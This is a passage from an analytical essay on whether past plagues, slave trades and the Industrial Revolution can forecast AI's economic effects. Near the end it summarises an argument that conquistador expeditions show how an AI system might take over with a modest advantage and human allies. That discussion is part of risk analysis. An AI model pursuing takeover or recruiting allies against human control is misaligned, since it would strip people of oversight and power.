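- Richer survivors spent more on goods made in towns, so the towns grew, and European towns were so filthy that more people died in them than were born.
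- Rulers collected more tax and spent it on wars, and armies spread disease.
- Growing trade spread disease too.

A made-up example shows how the first of these could work. Suppose births exceed deaths by 0.3 percent a year in the countryside, while deaths exceed births by 1.2 percent a year in the towns. If 5 percent of people live in towns, the population grows by about 0.2 percent a year and wages slowly fall. If 20 percent live in towns, the population does not grow, and wages can stay high indefinitely. A small rise in wages would not draw enough people into towns to stop population growth, but the large rise after a plague that killed 40 percent of the population might. The survivors' descendants would then keep their high incomes only as long as enough of them continued to die young.

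This would be a level shift. The model explains why incomes were higher in 1700, but not why they would keep growing afterwards. Explaining the Industrial Revolution also requires arguing that richer, more urban societies were more likely to invent things, which is plausible but much harder to test.

English wages count against the theory because they fell back to their old level, even though England industrialised first. Supporters can point to output per person and to the Low Countries as better evidence for it. The plague also struck Egypt and Syria, and neither industrialised early, so it cannot have been enough by itself. Voigtländer and Voth would say that Europe differed because of its constant wars and deadly towns, but with so few regions to compare, a theory with several causes will fit almost any outcome.

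The Black Death is still the best candidate for a disaster with lasting economic effects. There is reasonably good evidence that it changed who held power in western Europe, and perhaps raised incomes there, but only weak evidence that it caused modern growth.

### The slave trades, and false patterns on maps

Unlike a plague or a bombing campaign, the slave trades lasted for centuries. In 2008 the economist Nathan Nunn estimated how many people each African country lost to the trades across the Atlantic, the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean between 1400 and 1900. He combined shipping records with documents that listed enslaved people's ethnic groups. The countries that lost the most people are the poorest today.

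Nunn argues that earlier poverty doesn't explain this, because the trades took more people from densely populated areas, which were probably more prosperous. He got a similar result when he used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves to predict its losses. In later work with Leonard Wantchekon, he found that people from heavily raided ethnic groups trust their neighbours and even their relatives less than other Africans do. Many victims had been sold or tricked by people they knew, and the distrust this created could be one reason the damage lasted.

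Many other "persistence studies" have linked events centuries ago to present-day outcomes. The economic historian Morgan Kelly thinks a lot of them have found patterns that aren't there. Neighbouring places tend to be alike in climate, crops, religion and income, so fifty countries aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence. Two unrelated things that both vary smoothly across a map will often appear strongly correlated.

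Kelly tested this with 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that took similar values in nearby places. In most of the studies, the noise often predicted the modern outcome better than the real history did.

This shows that the usual statistics make such findings look far more certain than they are, not that the slave trades did no harm. Nunn's case also rests on other evidence, including the trust surveys and historical accounts of raiding, but the surveys also compare neighbouring groups and could have the same problem. Kelly's criticism weakens claims of lasting damage more than claims of recovery, because it explains how researchers find effects that don't exist. The Laos study is therefore more exposed to it than the Vietnam study, which found almost no effects and gave nearly the same results when Miguel and Roland allowed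 for similarities between nearby districts.

If Nunn is roughly right, the effect is still too small to see in a world average. If a region that would have produced 5 percent of the world's output is a third poorer as a result, world output is 1.7 percent lower, which is less than a year's growth at modern rates. On the ten-centimetre chart of world income described earlier, the line would end less than 2 millimetres lower. Gains and losses can also cancel out. If the plague made north-western Europe richer and Spain poorer, the European average would understate both changes.

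### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

The historical record can't include a disaster that killed everyone, such as an asteroid impact or a plague, because nobody would be left to write about it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of such disasters.

Their argument works for anything that makes observers less likely to exist. If *P* is the probability that a catastrophe happened and *Q* is the probability that observers exist afterwards, then

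*share of observers with a catastrophe in their past = P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)*

Suppose catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets, and only 50 of those struck still end up with observers. The 500 spared planets all have observers, so 550 planets have them in total, and 50 of these, or 9 percent, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who estimated the risk from their own planet's history would on average put it at 9 percent, when it was really 50 percent. As *Q* falls towards zero, so does the share of observers whose planet has a catastrophe in its past.

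In a 2024 working paper, the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that using the historical record to estimate the risk of extinction does not involve survivorship bias. An investor makes that mistake, for example, by looking only at funds that are still trading and overlooking the ones that failed.

The disagreement is over whether our survival is evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose the yearly risk from natural causes is either one in a million or one in 10,000. Humans have been around for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is about 82 percent at the lower risk and about one in 500 million at the higher. If survival is evidence, we can practically rule out the higher risk. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow could object that we were bound to find ourselves alive whichever figure is right, so our survival isn't evidence for either.

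That objection is weaker than it sounds. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have noticed any other result, but he still has good reason to think they missed on purpose. The example of the thousand planets does not refute this, because there are more observers where catastrophes are rare, even though observers see fewer catastrophes than actually happen. Thomas's side seems to have the stronger argument, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

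The dispute matters less for plagues and wars than for asteroids. Many people survived the Black Death and could record it. When *Q* is close to 1, the formula gives roughly *P*, so there is hardly any shadow over disasters of that size. Even if natural extinction is very unlikely, a long history without engineered viruses or advanced AI cannot show that those are safe.

### What past disasters can say about AI

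Past disasters are a reasonable guide to new ones of the same kind and size. If AI helped someone destroy power stations or ports, the bombing studies suggest that the affected places could recover within about two decades, as long as the attacks stopped. If AI contributed to a banking crisis, Cerra and Saxena's figures suggest that a country would probably lose about a tenth of its output permanently, even without any physical damage.

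Past plagues, wars and depressions are a poor guide to anything much larger. Muehlhauser quotes Nick Beckstead's comparison of humanity to a sapling tended by someone who knows little about trees. If the sapling has never lost 40 percent of its branches, that person cannot be confident that it would still grow into a redwood after losing them. Europe did survive the loss of 40 percent of its people, but most Europeans then were farmers who could feed themselves without electricity or imported fertiliser.

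Disasters are an even worse guide to how AI would affect growth if it worked as its developers hope. Two world wars didn't change the trend, but that doesn't mean AI won't. Wars and plagues destroy capital or kill people but leave the production process much as it was, whereas AI that replaced workers would change the process. In the Solow model, a bombing lowers the capital stock *K*, while automation raises the exponent on *K* because machines do more of the work.

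That change would also affect how well an economy recovers. With an exponent of one third, an economy that loses half its capital has output 5 percent below its old path after thirty years. With an exponent of two thirds, output falls 37 percent at first and is still about a fifth below the old path after thirty years. If machines did everything, the exponent would be 1. Output would halve and then grow at its old rate, so the economy would stay half as large as it would have been.

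## Whether the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for much faster growth

People who expect AI to speed up economic growth often point out that growth has sped up before. The Industrial Revolution supports their argument better if growth had already been accelerating for thousands of years than if it changed only once, in which case there may be no pattern to continue. People also dispute how large the change was, because Britain's annual growth rate rose fifteenfold but by only about one percentage point.

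### Garfinkel's search for an older trend

If Kremer's theory is right, growth should have sped up throughout the farming era. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for that speed-up and found very little evidence of it. He agrees that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains the rise at least as well as a long acceleration.

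Part of his case is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Maddison's figures are a weak check on Kremer's because, as *What We Owe the Future* points out, both rely on McEvedy and Jones's atlas.

Garfinkel also took the population figures at face value and fitted this equation to them:

*growth rate of population = a × P^b*

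*P* is world population. The growth rate is constant if *b* is 0, rises with population if *b* is above 0, and is proportional to population if *b* is 1, as in the simple version of Kremer's theory. With data up to 1700, Garfinkel's confidence interval for *b* ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. In Kremer's figures, population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, so the growth rate would have risen twelvefold at the top of the interval and fallen by almost two-thirds at the bottom. The test is evidence against a growth rate strictly proportional to population, but it can't distinguish strong acceleration from none.

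His 1700 cutoff matters because a fit that included the nineteenth century would give a positive *b* even if growth had been flat for ten thousand years and then jumped once. Such a fit would confirm only that growth is faster now than it used to be.

Garfinkel doubts the theory as well as the data. After some reading on the history of agriculture, he concluded that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much early growth came from new ideas, since farmers also cleared more land, acquired more animals and planted crops that had spread from elsewhere.

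Garfinkel's preferred evidence is archaeological. Researchers can estimate how a region's population changed by counting the charcoal, bones and other remains that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period. Many of the resulting population curves show one burst of growth, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. But changes in how people live also change what they leave behind, so an increase in remains doesn't necessarily mean that the population grew. Garfinkel himself gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question.

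### The population of the world in the year 1

Whether growth sped up before 1500 depends heavily on one number. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Suppose the first and last figures are right and the middle one is wrong:

| People in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
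| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.038% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

Kremer's population estimate for the year 1 implies that population growth was over 60 percent faster after that year than before it. If the true population was 36 percent higher, growth did not change, and if it was 50 percent higher, growth slowed. Raising the estimate for the year 1 increases growth before that year and reduces growth after it, and the second effect is much larger because the later period is much shorter. Published estimates for the year 1 run from 170 million to about 300 million, so errors of this size are quite possible.

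The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who leans towards the acceleration view, made a similar calculation in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the early figure is too low and the economy only doubled by 1500, the implied growth over the previous 10,000 years is hundredfold, which is much more plausible. Christiano provisionally accepted that the period from 1 to 1500 provides little evidence about acceleration. He still leaned towards the acceleration view, because he had lost one piece of evidence for it but had not found evidence against it.

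### Gradual acceleration or a change of regime

Christiano had two other reasons to favour a long acceleration. The first was that it is simpler than the main alternative, Hanson's series of growth modes, which needs three growth rates and two dates at which they switch. A theory with that many adjustable parts can fit many different histories, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. His second reason was that world growth kept rising after 1500, the only long period with reasonable data, whereas a sudden switch should have produced one jump followed by steady growth.

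However, a sudden switch in one place can look gradual in the world total. Suppose a region that produces 5 percent of the world's output jumps overnight to growth of 2 percent a year, while everywhere else continues at 0.1 percent:

| Years after the jump | World growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 150 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 1.4% |

World growth rises for two centuries, even though no region's growth rate changes after the first day, because the fast-growing region makes up more and more of the total. Garfinkel gave a similar reply without the numbers. He added that much of the Old World's population growth after 1500 probably came from a one-off piece of luck, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

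Garfinkel leans towards seeing the Industrial Revolution as a distinct transition, mainly because farming and industrial economies seem so different. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, most people were poor and uneducated, and hardly anyone did organised research. Christiano replied that so many differences are a reason to expect gradual change, unless something made them all arise together. Garfinkel thinks the changes did happen within the same few centuries, and that historians have plausible accounts of how one led to another. In Robert Allen's account, for example, trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to invent machines that replaced workers and burned coal.

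The location of the Industrial Revolution is harder to reconcile with the acceleration view. If larger populations have more ideas, it is odd that the breakthrough came in Britain, when China had about thirty times as many people but very little technical progress at the time. David Roodman, whose hyperbolic curve Garfinkel was partly questioning, suggested that a larger world population also means more societies trying different institutions, which others can then copy. That might explain why some society eventually succeeded, but not why so many others took a century or more to follow.

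Roodman objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether *b* equals 1, when any value above 0 eventually produces explosive growth. Roodman's own estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. But this estimate uses data from after 1700, so it has the problem Garfinkel identified. When Roodman fitted his model only to data before 1700, it implied about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be at least as high as it actually was. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in bursts.

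A few countries have much better records of income, though they cover less than a thousand years. Clark (2014), in the *Handbook of Economic Growth*, describes an abrupt change in England, where efficiency growth rose from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year within about 50 years of 1800. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, finds a more gradual change, with British income per person growing by 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870. Efficiency and income per person are different measures, since income can also rise because people work more or own more capital.

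Other work supports the view that growth built up slowly. *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) uses annual figures for six countries and rejects the idea that living standards did not grow over the long run before the Industrial Revolution, although sustained growth is recent. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) traces north-western Europe's growth after 1700 back to the fourteenth century. In China's Yangzi Delta, by contrast, periods of growth and decline alternated, and income eventually reached a new low.

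Britain's growth therefore probably built up over centuries, which is evidence against a sudden change. But growth that began in one part of Europe in the fourteenth century is also very different from a worldwide acceleration that began with farming. The data from before about 1300 are too poor to favour either view, and Garfinkel's description of "significant ignorance" seems right.

### The odds of another acceleration

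The view that growth has accelerated continuously gives the most dramatic forecast, but it doesn't fit well with the steady growth of the past century. If growth has instead jumped twice, with farming and with industry, Garfinkel thinks the chance of a third jump is above 50 percent, but that covers any time in the future. The chance for a given century depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of the economy. In years, two jumps in about 12,000 years come to roughly 2 percent per century. Christiano prefers doublings, because change happens faster when growth is faster. Each of Hanson's earlier growth modes lasted about eight doublings. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, the world economy doubles four times in a century, which would make the chance of a jump around 40 percent.

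Two events are too few to settle which method is better. Counting in doublings also weakens the case for expecting an acceleration, as another commenter noticed. A hundred years without faster growth meant little in the farming era, when a doubling took many centuries. Today the same period covers four doublings, so it is much stronger evidence that growth has stabilized.

The Industrial Revolution is least useful as a precedent if it was a one-off transition. If Britain grew because it escaped some barrier, such as dependence on plants and animals for energy, growth would jump again only if another barrier is now holding it back. AI might remove one such barrier, the limited number of people who can do research, but the Industrial Revolution provides little evidence that it would.

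In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers how much it matters whether past growth accelerated gradually or in jumps. His best guess is that gradual acceleration fits the past reasonably well, though he is far from confident. If growth turned out to have come in jumps, he would still think explosive growth plausible this century, because Hanson's extrapolation also predicts it. Even a fairly slow new growth mode, with output doubling every two years, would produce twenty doublings in forty years. But Karnofsky says there is no strong reason to expect new modes to follow the old pattern, and that his case would be "some amount weaker" without a long acceleration.

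He is probably right that his conclusion would survive. He expects explosive growth mainly because economic models predict it if AI automates both research and production, and those models don't depend on the world's population in the year 1. That also means the historical curve adds less to the case than its steepness suggests. Christiano concludes from the history only that another acceleration is a "maybe, maybe not", which is still enough to reject a firm assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

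### Fifteen times a very small number

Clancy thinks it is misleading to answer sceptics of 20 percent annual growth, as people often do, by saying that people in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as incredible. Britain's average growth before 1652 was so low that ten times that rate was only 0.7 percent a year. He finds that single years with growth that high were already relatively common when the Industrial Revolution began. Ten times today's 2 percent is 20 percent, and years with growth that high are much rarer.

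This is a fair reply, but the contrast is large mostly because the old average was so close to zero. As an average approaches zero, any given positive growth rate becomes a larger multiple of it, without limit. If annual growth in the Middle Ages had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it would have exceeded 0.7 percent in about 45 percent of years, even with almost no long-run progress.

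The same problem makes "fifteenfold" a fragile number. A modest error in the income estimate for 1252 changes the growth rate a great deal:

| Income in 1252, compared with the estimate | Growth per year, 1252–1652 | Speed-up to 1.02% | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 0.13% | 8-fold | 0.89 |
| As estimated | 0.07% | 15-fold | 0.95 |
| 20% higher | 0.02% | 42-fold | 1.00 |

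The rise in percentage points hardly changes, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that multiply today's growth rate by a factor from the Industrial Revolution.

The reply to sceptics still has some force if it is about how rich growth eventually makes people. Someone in 1700 would have seen plenty of years in which income rose by 1 percent, but never a country that kept this up. After 300 years of growth at 1 percent, people are about twenty times as rich, which would probably have sounded absurd in 1700. Halperin estimates that we are about ten times richer than our great-great-great-grandparents, who were only about twice as rich as people in the time of Jesus.

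### Measuring the change against ordinary ups and downs

Clancy proposes another way to carry the Industrial Revolution over to the present. He compares the rise in growth with how much growth varied from year to year, then asks what an equally large change would be today. The calculation is roughly

*comparable growth = today's growth + (rise then / variation then) × variation now*

He estimates that growth in the most advanced economies would reach around 2.8 percent a year, which is meaningfully faster than today but far less than a tenfold rise.

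The yardstick does not distinguish permanent changes in output from temporary ones. If a harvest fails, output might fall from 100 to 95 and return to 100 the next year. Growth is −5 percent and then +5.3 percent, even though the economy's long-run potential has not changed. Errors in the data have the same effect. If a historian's estimate for one year is too low, growth looks too slow that year and too fast the next. Temporary shocks and data errors both make medieval growth look more variable, and so make the Industrial Revolution look less unusual.

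Hypothetical figures show how much this could matter. In each row, growth rose by 0.95 percentage points in the past and starts from 2 percent today.

| What counts as ordinary variation | Variation then (points) | Variation now (points) | Comparable growth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| All year-to-year changes | 5 | 2 | 2.4% |
| The same, without errors in the medieval data | 3 | 2 | 2.6% |
| The same, without medieval harvests either | 1 | 2 | 3.9% |
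| Changes in 63-year averages | 0.08 | 0.25 | 5.0% |

The last row uses 63 years, the length of Clancy's period of fast growth, 1850 to 1913. It assumes that medieval ups and downs cancelled out completely and that modern ones never do. The second assumption is extreme, but Cerra and Saxena found that recessions often leave lasting losses. Averages over 400 years would give almost 10 percent.

So 2.8 percent is probably low, and the same history could reasonably support an estimate of 4 or 5 percent. An estimate of 20 percent is much harder to justify. If growth varies by 2 points today, medieval growth would have to have varied by only about a tenth of a point a year, which is impossible in an economy that depended on harvests.

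Clancy's formula can also mislead in the other direction. If central banks got better at preventing recessions and halved the variation in modern growth, the formula would halve the predicted acceleration, even though nothing about AI had changed. It measures how surprising a change in growth would be, but doesn't account for what might cause one. The calculation is therefore a good answer to people who cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for tenfold growth, but a poor forecast of AI's effects.

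Even some sceptics expect growth above 2.8 percent. Moll and Imas favour a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, which would be a rise of 2 to 3 percentage points. That rise would be at least twice as large as Britain's and would take a small fraction of the time.

### Britain at its fastest

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute makes a simpler comparison in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (2026). Britain's total output grew by 2.3 percent a year in its strongest period, the mid-1800s, while the American economy grew by 2.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2025.

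These totals include population growth. The American population grew by about 0.8 percent a year over those 25 years, so growth per person was roughly 1.4 percent. British growth per person was closer to 1 percent from 1850 to 1913, according to Clancy's figures. Britain, the centre of the Industrial Revolution, was therefore growing more slowly per person than the United States has in a period that many economists consider disappointing.

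The Industrial Revolution transformed Britain through moderate growth that continued for generations, rather than through a boom. Anyone who watched only the annual figures could have missed it. AI could be just as important without producing a year of spectacular growth. But Britain's peak growth rate isn't an upper limit, since countries catching up with richer ones have grown several times faster.

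British growth also changed slowly. On Clancy's dates, the growth rate rose fifteenfold over about two centuries, from 1652 to 1850. At the same proportional pace, a tenfold rise would take around 170 years. People who expect AI to produce a tenfold rise within a decade or two need a reason from outside the Industrial Revolution to think that this transition will be much faster, such as how quickly companies can copy software and build computers.

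### Evidence that could settle the disputes

Better population estimates could show whether growth accelerated before 1500. The error in the figure for the year 1 would have to be well under a third, and archaeologists would need similar estimates for several large regions that had little contact with each other. If Kremer is right, growth should speed up in most of these regions, and sooner in the larger ones, whereas Garfinkel's view implies separate bursts of growth and long flat stretches. National accounts for more of Asia would also help, since the feedback between people and ideas should have been strongest where most people lived. Finding a second large region like the Yangzi Delta, with no upward trend before 1800, would be strong evidence against the acceleration view.

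Clancy's yardstick is easier to check. Harvest records and prices could show how much of the variation in medieval growth came from the weather, and comparing averages over decades would remove most of the remaining variation. If those averages barely moved before 1650, the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the 2.8 percent figure suggests.

A small acceleration in growth would take much longer to detect than a large one. If growth typically varies by 2 points from year to year, economists would need about 25 years of data to be confident that the average had risen from 2 to 2.8 percent. A rise to 20 percent would be obvious within a year or two.

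## Whether forecasts from historical comparison are reliable

Even if better records settled what effects farming, steam power or the Black Death had, we would still not know which of these events AI resembles, or whether a resemblance is a reason to expect the same outcome. Philosophers have studied when reasoning by analogy works, and a few researchers have checked how often forecasts based on the past come true.

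### When a comparison supports a prediction

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and sometimes have moons, as the Earth does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, gives this as an example of very weak support. The similarities are real, but Reid had little reason to think that any of them produces life.

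More similarities can make a comparison weaker. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might exist on Mars. This argument is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because the planet was warmer then and cold makes life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. The features that two cases share must be causally connected to the outcome in the old case, and the new case must not be known to lack any essential feature of the old one. For example, physicists once learned a great deal by treating heat as a fluid, but on Hesse's account that comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

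Bartha thinks both requirements are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning matched the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause linking the twelve features to this one. Bartha also points out that we can't tell which differences are essential without knowing what the comparison is supposed to predict. He asks instead for a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the old case, and for no critical difference that would break this connection in the new case.

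Even a good comparison may show only that an idea is worth investigating, not how likely it is to be true. Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity by calling for an experiment. Forecasters can't run an experiment on the next fifty years, so they are tempted to treat a plausible comparison as if it were an experimental result.

Bartha's test gives different verdicts on AI and electricity, depending on the prediction:

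| Prediction from electricity | Why it was true of electricity | What could break the connection |
|---|---|---|
| AI's main effects will take decades | Owners had to redesign factories, and kept sound steam plants running | AI spreads over existing networks and might plan much of the redesign |
| Growth will stay near 2 percent | People still had to find the new ideas | AI might find them |
| Workers will move to other jobs | Electric machines needed people, and so did new industries | AI might do the new jobs too, as tractors and trucks did with horses' work |

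The comparison is strongest for the delay in adoption, because companies still have to reorganise around AI. It is much weaker for growth and jobs, because AI may differ from past technologies in exactly what sustained the old pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, therefore passes Bartha's test more easily than a forecast of steady growth does.

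### How the choice of cases sets the answer

Forecasters who disagree about AI often start from different lists of past events. Each of these reference classes has a reasonable claim to include AI:

| Reference class | What it suggests about AI | What AI would have to share |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Growth near its old rate, with gains over decades | People remain essential to production and research |
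| The rise of farming | Much faster growth, possibly with a worse life for the average person | More output supports a larger workforce |
| Nuclear weapons | A sudden change in military power, with little effect on growth | A few governments control the technology |
| Small expeditions that conquered empires | A group with few resources takes control within years | A moderate advantage over divided opponents |

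Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests comparing AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to earlier computing in the way it spreads. Combining these comparisons is sensible for listing what to prepare for, but less useful for forecasting a single growth rate, because each comparison gives a different one.

The nuclear comparison also shows that a reference class can be useful for one purpose but not another. Makrehchi notes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases them. Few states have the bomb, largely because the materials are scarce. The comparison is therefore a poor reason to expect treaties to contain AI, though it is still a fair warning that some mistakes may be irreversible. It gives more reason to expect treaties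 to contain the most advanced models, because their developers need enormous numbers of scarce chips.

Makrehchi says that history contains no true singularities, because societies eventually absorbed even the largest shocks. One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, but the Aztec and Inca states did not absorb that shock.

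Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, used three European conquests as precedents for AI takeover in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Malacca, a major Asian port, in 1511 with little more than a thousand. Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors had better but not vastly better technology, began with a tiny share of the world's resources, and knew little about the places they invaded. He infers that an AI system might not need an overwhelming advantage to take over.

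Critics replied that disease explained much of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, and an epidemic had probably helped to start the civil war that divided the Incas. Kokotajlo accepted that he should limit the lesson to times of chaos and disruption. Afonso's conquests are his best answer, because the people of the Indian Ocean had lived with Eurasian diseases for centuries. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies who wanted to end Aztec rule. An AI system would need similar allies, such as people or companies that expected to gain by helping it.

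Kokotajlo's list of three conquests leaves out expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four reached Mexico alive. Three successes are enough to support Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but estimating how often they succeed would require counting all the attempts.

Arithmetic shows how much the list matters. A simple rule for estimating a chance from very few cases, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

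*estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)*

Suppose a technology counts as a success if it permanently raised frontier growth. If the reference class is steam, electricity and computing, and none of them counts, the estimate is 20 percent. If steam counts because it powered the Industrial Revolution, the estimate rises to 40 percent. If the class is instead the agricultural and industrial revolutions, both count and the estimate is 75 percent.

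The 75 percent figure is the least trustworthy of the three. People put those two events in a class of their own because growth rose afterwards, so the class could not have included a development that failed to raise growth. A fairer class would include every development that looked as promising beforehand, but nobody has a complete list of those.

### A climate forecast based on three revolutions

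Climate economists need a forecast of AI's effect on growth because a larger economy usually emits more. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, income per person in the model grows by 1.8 percent a year in 2100. In their model, that rate rises to about 2.1 percent if AI resembles earlier information technology and to 4.1 percent if it resembles an industrial revolution.

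The difference is large enough to matter for the climate. If policy stays weak, projected warming by 2100 is 3.4°C above pre-industrial levels in the original model, 3.5°C with the modest version of AI, and 4.2°C with the revolutionary version.

To set the higher growth rate, Ye and colleagues looked at how much growth rose in three earlier revolutions. For steam, they used Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates of English productivity. For the second revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, and the digital revolution after 1970, they used world GDP per person. They chose the model's settings so that AI would multiply growth by about 2.3. The last two columns of the table compare multiplying the 1.8 percent baseline with adding the same number of percentage points.

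| Revolution | Growth per year before and after | Multiple | Baseline multiplied | Baseline plus the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (steam) | 0.2% to 0.5% | 2.5 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Second | 0.54% to 1.20% | 2.24 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Third (digital) | 1.20% to 2.50% | 2.08 | 3.7% | 3.1% |

The method assumes that a revolution multiplies growth. If the revolution adds percentage points instead, the steam-age figures give growth of 2.1 percent, the same as in the scenario where AI is just another information technology. The multiple for steam also depends on the measure used, and Clancy's fifteenfold rise would put growth in 2100 at 27 percent.

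The digital revolution is an even odder precedent, because computers are also the model for the modest scenario. World growth after 1970 included rapid catch-up in China and other poor countries. Much of the new technology came from the United States, but growth there was slower than in the previous two decades. It is hard to see how computers caused the doubling, so this case fails Hesse's test.

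The extended DICE model does not provide independent evidence for the 4.1 percent. Ye and colleagues set its equations for how AI speeds up research and replaces workers to match the historical multiples, because direct evidence on such a large effect is scarce. They call their two scenarios a lower and an upper bound, but 4.1 percent looks low for an upper bound, since even the sceptics Moll and Imas have a baseline that high for the United States.

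Their policy conclusion is more reliable than the growth rate because it doesn't depend on knowing whether growth will double. In both scenarios, limiting warming makes investment in AI more worthwhile by reducing climate damage that would otherwise lower the returns.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested forecasting by comparison in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Experts who relied on their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance.

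For other forecasts, the experts followed a more careful procedure. They listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and matched each to a possible outcome of the new conflict. The researchers then applied a fixed rule to these answers to produce a forecast, so the experts could not adjust the result to fit their hunches. Accuracy rose to 46 percent, and to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two past cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

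The experiments give good reason to write down several cases and rate them before looking at what they imply. They are weaker evidence that this method would help forecast AI's effects. Pay disputes are common, and people who have been through one can recognise what matters, but nobody alive experienced the original Industrial Revolution, and very few events resemble it. The experts in the best-performing group may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

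Forecasts that extend a trend have also failed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling. He turned this into a general law of acceleration and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later, the forecaster Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake when he fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. In the United States it has since reached about 92 percent.

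The two mistakes are easy to make from the same data. An S-shaped curve that follows the logistic equation starts out almost exactly like exponential growth:

*S-curve = K × x / (1 + x)*

*exponential = K × x*

An S-curve levels off at a ceiling, but early on it is close to an exponential, which grows by a fixed percentage each year. When the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11 percent higher, a gap that poor historical data could easily hide. When the S-curve is halfway up, the exponential is twice as high. Fisher and Severini conclude that disagreements about AI's future depend more on people's views of history than on technical facts. This conclusion is probably too strong, since whether AI can do research is partly a technical question, but it fits disputes over how long a curve will continue.

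AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, asked a narrower question, namely how often technologies jump ahead of their past trend. The researchers measured jumps in years. If a technology was improving by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic:

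| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least ten years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least a century | 15 |
| Trends with a jump of at least a century that was clearly outside the old pattern | 12 |
| Separate events that caused those clear, century-long jumps | 10 |

These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, the average trend had only about one clear jump equal to a century of progress per thousand years, or a chance of about 1 percent in any given decade. That average includes long early periods with poor data, so it is a rough starting point for estimating how likely AI is to jump ahead suddenly on some measure.

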